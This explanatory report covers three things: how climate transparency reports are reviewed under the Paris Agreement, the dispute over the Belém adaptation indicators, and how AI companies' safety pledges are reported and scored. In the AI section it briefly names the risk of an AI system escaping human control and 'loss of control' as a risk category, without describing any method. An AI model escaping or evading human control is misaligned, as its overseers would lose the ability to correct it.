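| It has not explained how its indicator relates to its pledge | Recommend that it explain |
| It has no value for 2023 | Recommend that it report one |
| It left out projections and cited flexibility | Encourage it to report them |
| It cited flexibility but named no lack of capacity | Recommend that it name one |
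| It named a lack of capacity that is hard to believe | Nothing |

Reviewers can recommend an improvement even when a country is allowed to follow a looser rule, if it fails to meet that rule. UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026), the reviewers' handbook, gives the example of a country that may use inventory data three years old instead of two. The reviewers recommend an improvement if the data are four years old, but if the data are three years old, they may not even encourage the country to do better.

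By September 2025, the secretariat had looked at eight published review reports and the issues raised in 32 reviews. According to a secretariat official's presentation, *Experience from the first cycle of BTR reviews* (Srivastava, 2025), the only significant problems reviewers had found in the tracking of pledges concerned transparency and completeness, not accuracy, consistency or comparability. The indicators may still not have been comparable, because a reviewer has no rule to cite when two neighbouring countries measure different things.

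Some of the indicators were unclear. The UNFCCC slide deck *Lessons from BTR1 submissions* (2026) gives the example of "energy efficiency", which could mean energy use per unit of GDP or per person. Reviewers can ask a country which it means, but they are not allowed to object that it should have chosen a different indicator.

Officials who have been through a review describe it as useful but laborious. It turns up many small inconsistencies, according to PATPA's *Technical Expert Review* (2026), and countries cannot act on some recommendations because they lack data or money.

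The EU and its member states have a joint pledge, so reviewers consider progress toward it only once. They did so in Brussels from 17 to 21 February 2025, and the UNFCCC secretariat published the result as the *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* of the EU. For each of the 27 member states, reviewers only check whether it has reported the same information on the joint pledge as the EU, or referred to the EU's information. If France's figures differ from the EU's, for instance, reviewers recommend a correction.

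### Which indicators count?

It is hard to check an indicator without judging it. Suppose country A reports its emissions and the number of electric cars on its roads, and both are rising. In May 2026, the UNFCCC secretariat suggested in *Proposed approaches for the BTR review issues* that reviewers in such cases would ask A to confirm which indicators relate directly to its target, then consider progress only on those.

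The lead reviewers met later that month and could not agree on this (UNFCCC, *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports*, 2026). This may be because setting an indicator aside, even with the country's consent, comes close to calling it inappropriate. Under the guidance they had agreed on in 2025, reviewers should consider each of a country's indicators separately. So A would get one comment on its emissions and another on its cars, and readers would have to decide which matters more.

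Under the agreed approach to pledges that depend on foreign support, the country itself reports whether its conditions were met, and reviewers do not check. If it reports that the conditions were only partly met, reviewers leave the conditional target out of their assessment unless the country asks them to include it. A government that received most of the money it wanted can therefore avoid an assessment of its more ambitious target by reporting, perhaps truthfully, that some of the money did not arrive.

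The old dispute over narrative formats also came back. The secretariat's proposal treated paragraph 79 as a choice between narrative and table, with a recommendation to use the table only for numerical information. The lead reviewers agreed on wording that sounds stricter, with a recommendation whenever information is available only as narrative. But they tied this to "the applicable provision", which for indicators is paragraph 79, and that paragraph still contains the words "as applicable".

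### Questions from other governments

Multilateral consideration of progress comes after the expert review. Three months before the session, an online platform opens where any Party may submit written questions. The reporting country should answer at least a month before the session, though it may ignore questions that arrive in the last two months. At the session it presents its report and takes more questions. Campaigners can attend as observers and anyone can watch online, but only governments may ask questions.

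The expert teams may not judge indicators, but other governments may. A diplomat could ask country C why it doesn't track the emissions of its power stations, and C could reply that the question is out of scope. The secretariat later publishes the questions, the answers and a recording, but nobody issues a verdict.

In June 2026, 37 countries presented their reports in Bonn, the most so far. According to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026), 25 Parties submitted 148 questions, an average of four per presenting country. About half concerned pledges and policies to cut emissions. China, the world's largest emitter, shared its session with seven other countries, including Bhutan and the Maldives.

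The Center for Global Sustainability judged in October 2026 that the expert reviews had been constructive, but that governments and civil society had given the public stage far less attention than its designers envisioned. GIZ's *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) reports that officials who prepare the reports debated at PATPA's 2025 retreat whether the public sessions added any value. Some wanted to limit the number of written questions, and others asked for a "positive vibes" approach because the purpose was sharing, not reviewing. One participant, though, called the sessions among the best at the climate talks because they focus on implementation.

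The sessions also come late. The data in the first reports could end at 2022, so a minister presenting in June 2026 might have had to answer for emissions from three and a half years earlier, possibly under another government.

By 19 November 2026, experts had carried out 112 reviews and 80 Parties had taken part in the public stage, according to the UNFCCC draft that failed in Antalya. In July the compliance committee expected 108 Parties to still need to take part after the November session. At 37 Parties a session and two sessions a year, they would finish in the middle of 2028. The third round of reports is due at the end of that year.

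### When a report never arrives

The Paris Agreement's Implementation and Compliance Committee has 12 members. Its founding rules, the UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* (in decision 20/CMA.1), describe it as facilitative and non-adversarial. The committee must open a case when a Party has not communicated a climate pledge (NDC), filed a mandatory report or taken part in multilateral consideration. In such a case, it may not address the content of the pledge or report. It can talk to the government, help it find support, recommend an action plan or publish a finding that the report is missing.

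The Committee opened 208 cases in 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). There were more cases than Parties because some Parties lacked both a new pledge (NDC) and a first report. The Committee sent letters and reminders and offered consultations. By July 2026, 14 Parties had still not reported everything required, and 45 had not communicated a new NDC.

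It is hard to tell how much the letters helped. Between early October 2025 and March 2026, Parties submitted 75 new pledges and 13 overdue mandatory reports. But the COP30 climate conference took place in November 2025, and many governments would have published their pledges around then anyway. Over the next four months, only one more Party completed its mandatory reports.

The Committee can also look at the quality of a report that shows "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules, but only if the country consents. A reviewer's repeated recommendation could reach the Committee only by this route. In May 2026 the Committee was still working out, with help from the lead reviewers, what "significant and persistent" should mean.

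### Stricter for some countries, looser for others

Reviewers of developing countries already faced these limits before the Paris Agreement, but some were new for reviewers of developed countries. Under the Kyoto Protocol, expert teams assessed whether a developed country was carrying out its commitments and could refer questions to a compliance committee. Later rules called for a "rigorous, robust and transparent" assessment of developed countries' progress toward their targets. Developing countries went through a milder process that did not consider whether they had met their targets.

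van Deursen and Gupta (2024), in *Is Enhanced Transparency the “Backbone” of the Paris Agreement?*, traced how governments argued over this. They read reports of 25 negotiating sessions between 2009 and 2015 and compared the countries' positions with the rules that followed. Developing countries had wanted stricter reporting and review for developed countries than for themselves. The outcome was a common system that demands much more of developing countries than before, while in some respects review of developed countries became weaker. The promise to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", for instance, had previously applied only to developing countries.

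Developed countries gave up binding targets, and the review of their performance became gentler at the same time. This weakens the popular claim that strict reporting makes up for voluntary pledges. But these countries had long reported in detail, so there was less room to ask more of them.

### Does reporting make countries do more?

Supporters expect the framework to raise effort in several ways. Publicity lets other governments and voters pressure a country that is falling behind. Ministries learn about their own emissions and policies by reporting on them regularly. And a government that sees others keeping their promises may trust them enough to do more itself.

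Publicity works only if the reports show who is falling behind. The secretariat could judge progress for most Parties, but the results depend on how hard each pledge is to meet, which neither the country nor its reviewers have to assess. Van Deursen and Gupta conclude that this detailed reporting does not make countries' efforts comparable.

Somebody also has to read the reports and act on them. Attendance at the public stage in Bonn is thin, which is a bad sign, though voters and campaigners could still use the reports in their own countries without watching the sessions. Gupta and van Asselt, in *Transparency in Multilateral Climate Politics* (2019), found that disclosing more information does not necessarily make states more accountable to one another.

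Finally, the government under pressure has to respond by cutting emissions faster, but it could instead make its next pledge easier or pick an indicator that is likely to improve anyway. Each new pledge should go beyond the last, but reviewers are not allowed to enforce this. Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts (2019) were sceptical that transparency would raise ambition, and the title of their study refers to its "(Un)likely Impact".

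There is better evidence for learning. Officials at the PATPA retreat reported new data systems, legal duties on agencies to supply data, and closer cooperation between ministries. Several countries had published emission projections for the first time. These improvements in reporting can lead to better climate policy if the people who write the next pledge use the results, but the same officials noted that in most countries different experts write the reports and the pledges.

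Help with reporting can also serve the donor more than the recipient. Van Deursen and Gupta cite a 2021 study by Konrad and colleagues, which argued that training programmes favour reporting on emissions, a priority for donors. Many recipient countries may need more urgently to report on adaptation and finance.

Many developed countries told the secretariat that reporting and review build confidence among Parties and foster ambition (UNFCCC, 2025). Their view deserves some weight because they have long experience of such reviews. But they also pushed for the common system, and a government that says it trusts others more has not necessarily cut emissions as a result.

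None of this research measures whether the new framework has changed emissions. Van Deursen and Gupta studied rules and negotiating positions, and the two 2019 studies appeared years before the first reports. A good test would compare similar countries with and without review, but nearly every large emitter has to report. The least developed countries and small island states can choose whether to report, but those that do probably differ from the rest, for example in having more staff or a stronger interest in climate policy.

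Defenders reply that critics expect the wrong thing. C2ES's *Capitalizing On Transparency to Accelerate Climate Action* argues that the Paris Agreement is working as intended because it shows what countries are doing and what they still need to do together. The paper describes the non-punitive design as an advantage, since governments can talk more productively when they are not being judged. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected reviewers to act as judges, but it doesn't show that the talks lead to more action, which is supporters' main reason for holding them.

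C2ES's *Tracking Progress Under the Paris Agreement* also describes ways to raise the political profile of the public stage and suggests that countries could use it to discuss the conditions attached to pledges. The expert reviewers do not check whether those conditions were met, so these discussions would fill a gap without changing the reviewers' mandate.

### When a country leaves

A government that rejects the whole arrangement can leave under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, which lets a Party withdraw with one year's notice once it has belonged for three years. The United States has done so twice. It left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, and gave notice again in January 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

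Its reporting had begun to lapse before then. The previous administration filed a first transparency report, but the United States did not submit the annual greenhouse gas inventory due in April 2025. It was still a Party at the time, and the 1992 Convention also required the inventory. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained the inventory through a freedom of information request and published it. In January 2026 the US government announced that it would leave the Convention as well.

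The United States therefore does not have to submit a second transparency report at the end of 2026. In 2021 it pledged to cut its emissions to 50 to 52 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030, but unless it rejoins, it will not have to report whether it met that target. Outsiders can still estimate its emissions from fuel statistics and other data, but they cannot require an American official to explain the figures to other governments.

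The checks are mild partly for fear that strict ones would drive countries away. The United States left even with mild checks, though stricter ones might have driven out more countries.

A country that leaves also drops out of the compliance figures. The Committee's July 2026 count covers 119 Parties with a duty to report, one fewer than Moosmann's count of the first round. A Party that stays and files nothing is counted among the 14 with missing reports, but the United States is no longer counted.

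## Choosing indicators for adaptation, which has no common unit

Adaptation means reducing the harm from climate change, for example by building sea walls, breeding crops that survive drought or warning people before a storm. If a government picks an odd indicator for an emissions pledge, outsiders can at least compare it with the country's greenhouse gas inventory. Adaptation has no such inventory, and governments can choose whether to include a chapter on it in their transparency reports.

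Governments have tried for years to agree on how to measure adaptation. In November 2025, in Belém, Brazil, they adopted a list of 59 indicators, which each country may use or ignore.

### Why there is no tonne of adaptation

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but a sea wall protects only the people behind it, and mangroves in Vietnam do not make up for missing heat shelters in Spain. The annex to the UNFCCC decision from Belém accordingly begins by calling adaptation "context-specific".

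The benefits can also take decades to appear. If a government plants mangroves in 2026, they may not face a serious cyclone until 2045, and until then the government can report little except that the trees are alive. Even then, the benefit is the damage they prevent, which nobody can observe. A policy's effect on emissions is also hard to isolate, but country A at least has an emissions figure for both years.

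Measuring adaptation in money can rank projects differently from counting the homes they protect. Suppose one flood wall protects 1,000 homes worth $500,000 each in a rich city, and another protects 20,000 homes worth $5,000 each in a poor river delta. The first wall protects $500 million of property and the second $100 million, but the second protects 20 times as many homes. Counting lives would leave out damage to harvests and temples.

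CO2 equivalent also rests on a choice, to compare gases over 100 years, but the gases it combines all trap heat. Lives, harvests and temples share no such physical property. Weighting them against each other would require a moral judgment that nearly 200 governments would have to agree on.

### Ten years from the goal to a list

Article 7 of the Paris Agreement set a "global goal on adaptation": to enhance adaptive capacity, strengthen resilience and reduce vulnerability. It did not include a number. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) traces what followed:

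| Year | Conference | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Paris | Governments set the goal |
| 2021 | Glasgow | They start a work programme on what it means |
| 2022 | Sharm el-Sheikh | They begin to develop a framework |
| 2023 | Dubai | They adopt targets and ask experts for indicators |
| 2024 | Baku | They give the experts further guidance |
| 2025 | Belém | They adopt 59 indicators |

By contrast, most of the rules for reporting on emissions took three years. Part of the difference is that governments waited six years to start work on the adaptation goal, but emissions negotiators could also rely on the IPCC's existing methods.

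The Dubai decision, 2/CMA.5, set 11 targets. Seven cover the themes of water, food, health, ecosystems, infrastructure, poverty and cultural heritage. The other four cover the stages of adaptation policy, which are assessing risks, planning, carrying out the plans and monitoring the results. The stage targets have dates, such as early warning systems in every country by 2027 and national plans by 2030. The theme targets use wording like "significantly reducing climate-induced water scarcity" and give no figure to reach, so a country could not calculate its progress toward that target even with a perfect indicator of water scarcity.

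The search for indicators was called the UAE–Belém work programme, after the country where it began and the city where it was due to end. Experts started with thousands of candidates and had narrowed them to 100 by the autumn of 2025. They presented their final list at a workshop on 3 and 4 October, according to UNFCCC's *Workshop under the United Arab Emirates–Belém work programme* (2025). They left governments several options for indicators of "means of implementation", the UN term for money, technology and training.

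### The objections in Belém

The Brazilian presidency's draft of 3 a.m. on 21 November, UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2025), replaced the 100 indicators with 59. The president of the talks, André Corrêa do Lago, declared the decision adopted the next day while several delegations were trying to object.

Panama complained that the text had arrived very late and erased two years of expert work. Uruguay, Argentina, Paraguay and Ecuador supported Panama. The EU said it could not accept the decision, and Canada expected the new indicators to make reporting more complex and less comprehensive. Sierra Leone called the indicators unclear, unmeasurable and in many cases unusable, but was willing to keep working on them. After a break of more than an hour, Corrêa do Lago announced that the decision stood. Supporters of the way forward included the African Group, the least developed countries,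 China and India, so the dispute did not divide rich countries from poor ones.

Third World Network describes the 59 indicators as based on the experts' list. Switzerland complained that the presidency had modified the experts' indicators instead of selecting from them. This matters because an indicator is usable only with a definition, a unit, a data source and a method, which specialists call its metadata. If an indicator is rewritten, its old definition may no longer fit.

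The list is vague in many places. Twenty-six of the 59 indicators are defined as the "level" or "extent" of something. Some of these, such as crop yields, have an obvious unit, but the "level of resilience of ecosystems" does not. Nineteen include a phrase such as "including as an outcome of adaptation actions where applicable", but don't suggest how to tell whether those actions caused the outcome.

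The list also has gaps. Cultural heritage has five indicators, but the infrastructure target, which aims at "continuous essential services for all", has only two. One is the share of settlement upgrading programmes that include adaptation measures and keep local people involved, and the other is the share of vulnerable infrastructure and settlements that have moved somewhere safer. Neither measures whether the electricity stays on after a storm, and the second doesn't count a town that builds a good flood barrier instead of moving.

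### Why governments insisted on voluntary use

Decision 12/CMA.7 surrounds the list with disclaimers. According to the UNFCCC text, the indicators:

- are voluntary and should not add to the reporting burden
- are not intended as a basis for comparing Parties
- do not create benchmarks, standard global methods or a compliance system
- may never be a condition for a developing country's access to climate funds under the Convention or the Paris Agreement
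- create no new financial obligations and no liability.

The disclaimers protect different governments from different risks. A poor country might fear that a fund would demand good scores before paying for a sea wall, even though the country needs the wall because its scores are bad. A small climate office might fear having to report on 59 more indicators. For rich countries, an indicator that shows people in danger could be used to argue that those people are owed money. The clause on financial obligations guards against that, and Panama called the clause unacceptable.

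Opponents of comparison also make a fair technical argument that, without an agreed way to adjust for geography, a ranking of countries would mostly show where the hazards are. Bangladesh would probably have more flood deaths than Sweden even if it were better governed, because far more of its people live on low, crowded land.

But developing countries wanted the opposite approach to finance. In Belém, governments had called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035. In Antalya a year later, the main bloc of developing countries objected to "a goal without a baseline, a trajectory and a means of tracking", as Hong reports in *Parties clash over adaptation finance* (2026). The same description fits the global goal on adaptation, but finance has a common unit, so governments could agree on a baseline if they wanted to. They did not do so in Antalya, where they were undecided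 on a proposed target of $120 billion, according to Carbon Brief.

### What COP31 decided

The Belém decision left the methods for later. It called for better metadata by November 2027 and started a two-year process, the Belém–Addis vision, to write guidance on using the indicators. C2ES's *Considerations for the Belem Addis Vision on Adaptation* (2026) reported that governments still had no substantive agreement on the technical or political issues by June 2026, and described the mandate as broad and unclear.

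Just before the Antalya conference, Hindustan Times' *At stake this COP31* (2026) warned that without a technical task force, a full assessment of how the world is adapting could be delayed until 2033.

Governments did agree to the task force in Antalya. It will improve the indicators and draw on voluntary tests by countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. A draft from three days before the conference ended, UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), would have given the task force until November 2027 to write a factsheet for each of the 59 indicators. Governments had adopted the indicators a year earlier, and the draft also asked the task force to identify which of them still had no method.

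The methods are therefore due 12 years after the goal. A review of the indicators is to follow in 2029.

### Testing three of the indicators

The Belém list includes three types of indicator. Plan indicators record whether a plan or policy exists, activity indicators measure what a government does, and outcome indicators measure what happens to people or nature. For example, suppose country F has 10 million people and a coast exposed to cyclones.

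One indicator is whether a country has national adaptation plans, policies or strategies in place. F can change its answer from "no" to "yes" by publishing a document that a foreign consultant wrote and no ministry has read. Publishing it doesn't by itself make F's people safer, but the indicator has some value because a country without any plan is probably less prepared.

Another indicator measures how much of its plan a country has carried out. If F planned 10 cyclone shelters and built all 10, it scores 100 per cent, while a neighbour that planned 200 and built 120 scores 60 per cent. A country can therefore look better by promising less, as with emissions pledges.

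One activity indicator is the number of people per 100,000 covered by early warning information. F buys a text-message warning system, and coverage rises from 40,000 to 90,000 per 100,000, adding 5 million people. The warnings may help many of them survive the next cyclone. But if they don't trust the messages, or have no shelter to go to, F has improved its indicator without making them safer.

A related indicator on the list, the share of at-risk people protected by evacuation after a warning, is closer to the outcome. F could still raise this share by ordering needless evacuations, though people might then ignore the next order.

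The number of people per 100,000 who die or go missing in climate-related disasters is an outcome indicator. It measures something everyone cares about, and F can't improve it with paperwork. But suppose a cyclone kills 500 people in 2024, or 5 per 100,000, and minor floods kill 20 in 2026, or 0.2 per 100,000. The indicator has improved by 96 per cent because there was no cyclone in 2026. An average over several decades would be more reliable, but governments report every two years.

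One of the health indicators tries to correct for this by comparing deaths with "counterfactual rates", the deaths expected otherwise. If a cyclone kills 200 people in F, one model might estimate that 800 would have died without the shelters and warnings, and another might estimate 300. F would then have prevented either 600 deaths or 100. Since the decision sets no standard method, F can choose the model that makes it look better. Country B had the same problem with its emissions baseline, but its actual emissions were informative even without the forecast.

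F's results would be more convincing if it reported several of these indicators together. If more people received warnings, more of them evacuated, and fewer died in storms of similar strength, the shelters and warnings probably helped.

### What a common menu adds

A menu of indicators saves work for a small climate office, which no longer has to start from scratch. *From aspiration to application* (2026), from the London research institute IIED, recommends that governments pilot a small subset first, to clarify definitions and find gaps in the data.

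The list also makes omissions easier to notice. When each country invents its own indicators, readers may not think to ask what it left out. With a shared list, they can see that a government has reported its plans but not deaths from storms, though they cannot force it to report those deaths.

allAfrica's *Climate Adaptation Has a New Global Plan* goes further and argues that countries now have a shared way to understand whether the world is getting better at adapting. That is too generous for now. Two governments can both report how many people early warnings cover, while one counts everyone with a mobile phone and the other counts only villages with a siren. They have a shared topic but not a shared measurement. The task force's factsheets could narrow the difference if countries choose to follow them.

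Countries can already use the indicators in their second transparency reports, although *Unpacking the Belém decision on the Global Goal on Adaptation (GGA)* cautions that gaps in data, capacity and methods may limit early use. Indicators with a yes-or-no answer or a status may be among the easier ones to test, according to OECD's *What was agreed in Belém and why does it matter?* (2026). These often track whether a country has a plan, and they are also the easiest to add up, since this only requires counting the countries that have one. When the second global stocktake concludes in 2028, governments will probably have a fairly good idea of how many countries have plans, but know much less about whether people are safer.

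## AI safety pledges and how they are reported

AI safety pledges have no common unit of measurement either. They are public promises by states or companies to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as the risk that an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. Companies have made more specific promises than governments, which have mostly promised to cooperate, though a few have passed laws that require companies to publish their safety plans.

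### What governments have promised

Governments have made their promises at a series of summits, starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Six months later, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU declared their "common dedication" to cooperation on AI in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, available from the Australian government. The next day, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A threshold is a level of capability at which a model could pose a severe risk unless its developer adds safeguards. Shared thresholds would have been something like a common measure, but the ministers promised only to work on them.

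*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that China signed the Bletchley declaration and the 2025 Paris declaration but not the Seoul one. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign in Paris, where, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the rhetoric was more about the benefits of AI than its risks. The 2026 summit in New Delhi was called the "AI Impact Summit" and ended with another non-binding declaration.

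No summit has created anything like a biennial transparency report for governments. A government could truthfully announce that its officials had attended three meetings on thresholds, but this would not show how far the work had progressed.

### What companies have promised

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more signed later. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover the most capable general-purpose models. Four more had joined by February 2025.

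*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, commits each company to assessing the risks of its models, including before release, and to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable". Each company also promises to explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and, if it cannot keep them there, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

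The company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. It may define them by what the model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by something else, as long as it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed them. Companies may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

Each company was to publish its plans in a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By May 2025, 12 companies had one, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, names six signatories without a framework, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The difference appears to depend on whether IBM's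 summary of its existing AI governance and Samsung's framework for AI on its own devices count as safety frameworks.

Two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

### Six types of promise

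The Seoul text contains several different types of promise:

| Promise | What one could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Tests, hours of testing, outside testers | Whether the tests would have found the danger |
| Set risk thresholds | Thresholds set, thresholds crossed | Whether a threshold is too high |
| Secure model weights | Security controls, known thefts | Thefts nobody noticed |
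| Publish reports | Reports, topics covered | Whether the reports are accurate |
| Do or fund safety research | Money, staff, papers | Whether the research makes models safer |
| Stop if risks are too high | Pauses | Whether a company that never paused should have |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

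Suppose company P gives outside experts 500 hours to test each model before release, while company Q spends $20 million a year on safety research. Hours of testing can't be compared directly with dollars of research. Converting the hours into dollars would show how much each company spent, but not how much safer anyone is.

Two promises of the same type can be just as hard to compare. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold might be that a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while a risk threshold might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. To convert one into the other, someone would have to estimate how many novices would try and how many would succeed.

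Some promises can be checked with a simple yes or no. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A journalist could establish this without a unit of measurement because the promise named a specific action and the institute was waiting for access.

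### The reporting schemes

By late 2026, companies report on AI safety under several schemes, some voluntary and some backed by law:

| Scheme | Who reports | Format | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Each company's own framework | No schedule after February 2025 | Nobody |
| Hiroshima Process | Any organisation that volunteers | Answers to set questions | Yearly updates invited | Nobody |
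| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Framework, plus a report on each model | Framework reviewed yearly; a report before each release | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Published framework, plus a report on each new model | Framework reviewed yearly; a report at each release | The state's attorney general |

In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for AI developers, as part of the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report on these actions by answering a questionnaire, described in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The first round produced 25 reports. The OECD publishes the reports but does not endorse or certify their contents, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*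 notes.

Every organisation answers the same questions but chooses what evidence to give. According to a summary from the Mexican university UDLAP, most of the first reports described risk management in general terms with few numbers, and the freedom to choose evidence sometimes made them hard to compare.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version with separate questions for companies that develop models and companies that use them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, according to the OECD (2026). They included OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had pledged to take part in the first round, were not on the list at launch. Wider participation can help small businesses that want to learn from one another, but reports from organisations such as schools have little to do with catastrophic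 risk.

The EU scheme has more force because it is backed by a law, the AI Act, which imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to send the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A company that does not sign must show compliance some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models.

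The code limits a company's freedom to choose what it measures. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also define measurable levels of risk, but it still chooses the tests and sets the boundaries between levels. The code requires a public summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, so much of the material goes only to the AI Office.

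SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, makes developers of the largest models publish a framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law sets the topics a framework must cover but not the thresholds, so a company with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments to violate than one that made precise promises.

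New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. Many of these rules grew out of voluntary promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

All four schemes in the table therefore let companies choose their own measures to some extent. The Seoul commitments leave them the most freedom and the EU code the least.

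### Scoring the White House promises

The White House never set up a way to monitor the voluntary commitments AI companies made to it in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

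A company can score zero and still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. The companies had also never promised to publish evidence, except in the commitment on public reporting.

High scores can mislead too. Watermarking and related ways to label AI-made content had the best average, 92 per cent, but half of the companies had nothing to label because they made no audio or image models. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 84 per cent.

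The total also depends on how the researchers divided the text into indicators. Each indicator counts equally, and public reporting has seven while weight security has three. A company that left its weights unprotected could still score 90 per cent.

Turning promises into yes-or-no questions still required judgment. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent, and the whole team then settled the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a commitment to "protect children" with no indication of how.

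### Scoring frameworks and practices

Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks for wording like "we may consider" than for "we will", and ignored everything a company had published outside its framework.

Scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The low scores therefore reflect both an ambitious standard and companies' failure to adopt what their competitors had already put in writing. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

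Scoring the text of a company's safety framework cannot show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share test results but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, omitted them.

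The Future of Life Institute assesses AI companies' practices as well as their promises. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area. Five companies answered a questionnaire. The institute averaged the grades, and no company scored above a C+. In "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the highest grade was a D+.

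Two of the 37 indicators measure whether a company did what the institute asked more than how safe the company is. One is whether the company answered the questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably reject the ban and still be careful about safety.

### Why the scorers disagree

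| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Text of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall practice, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 0.65 |

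Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three scorecards, but the other companies' scores vary more from one to another. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it contained more explicit threat scenarios, while DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind does much better in the index, which also covers research and testing. On AI Lab Watch, DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

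The scorers also judged the same conduct by different standards. Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of abuse, but they wanted to credit any constructive step, and gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called Meta "notorious" for problems with children's safety and cited a $375 million jury finding against it. Both judgments can be right, because Meta can take a constructive step and still have a poor record.

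Missing evidence causes further disagreement. Some of the institute's reviewers found little to assess in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they differed.

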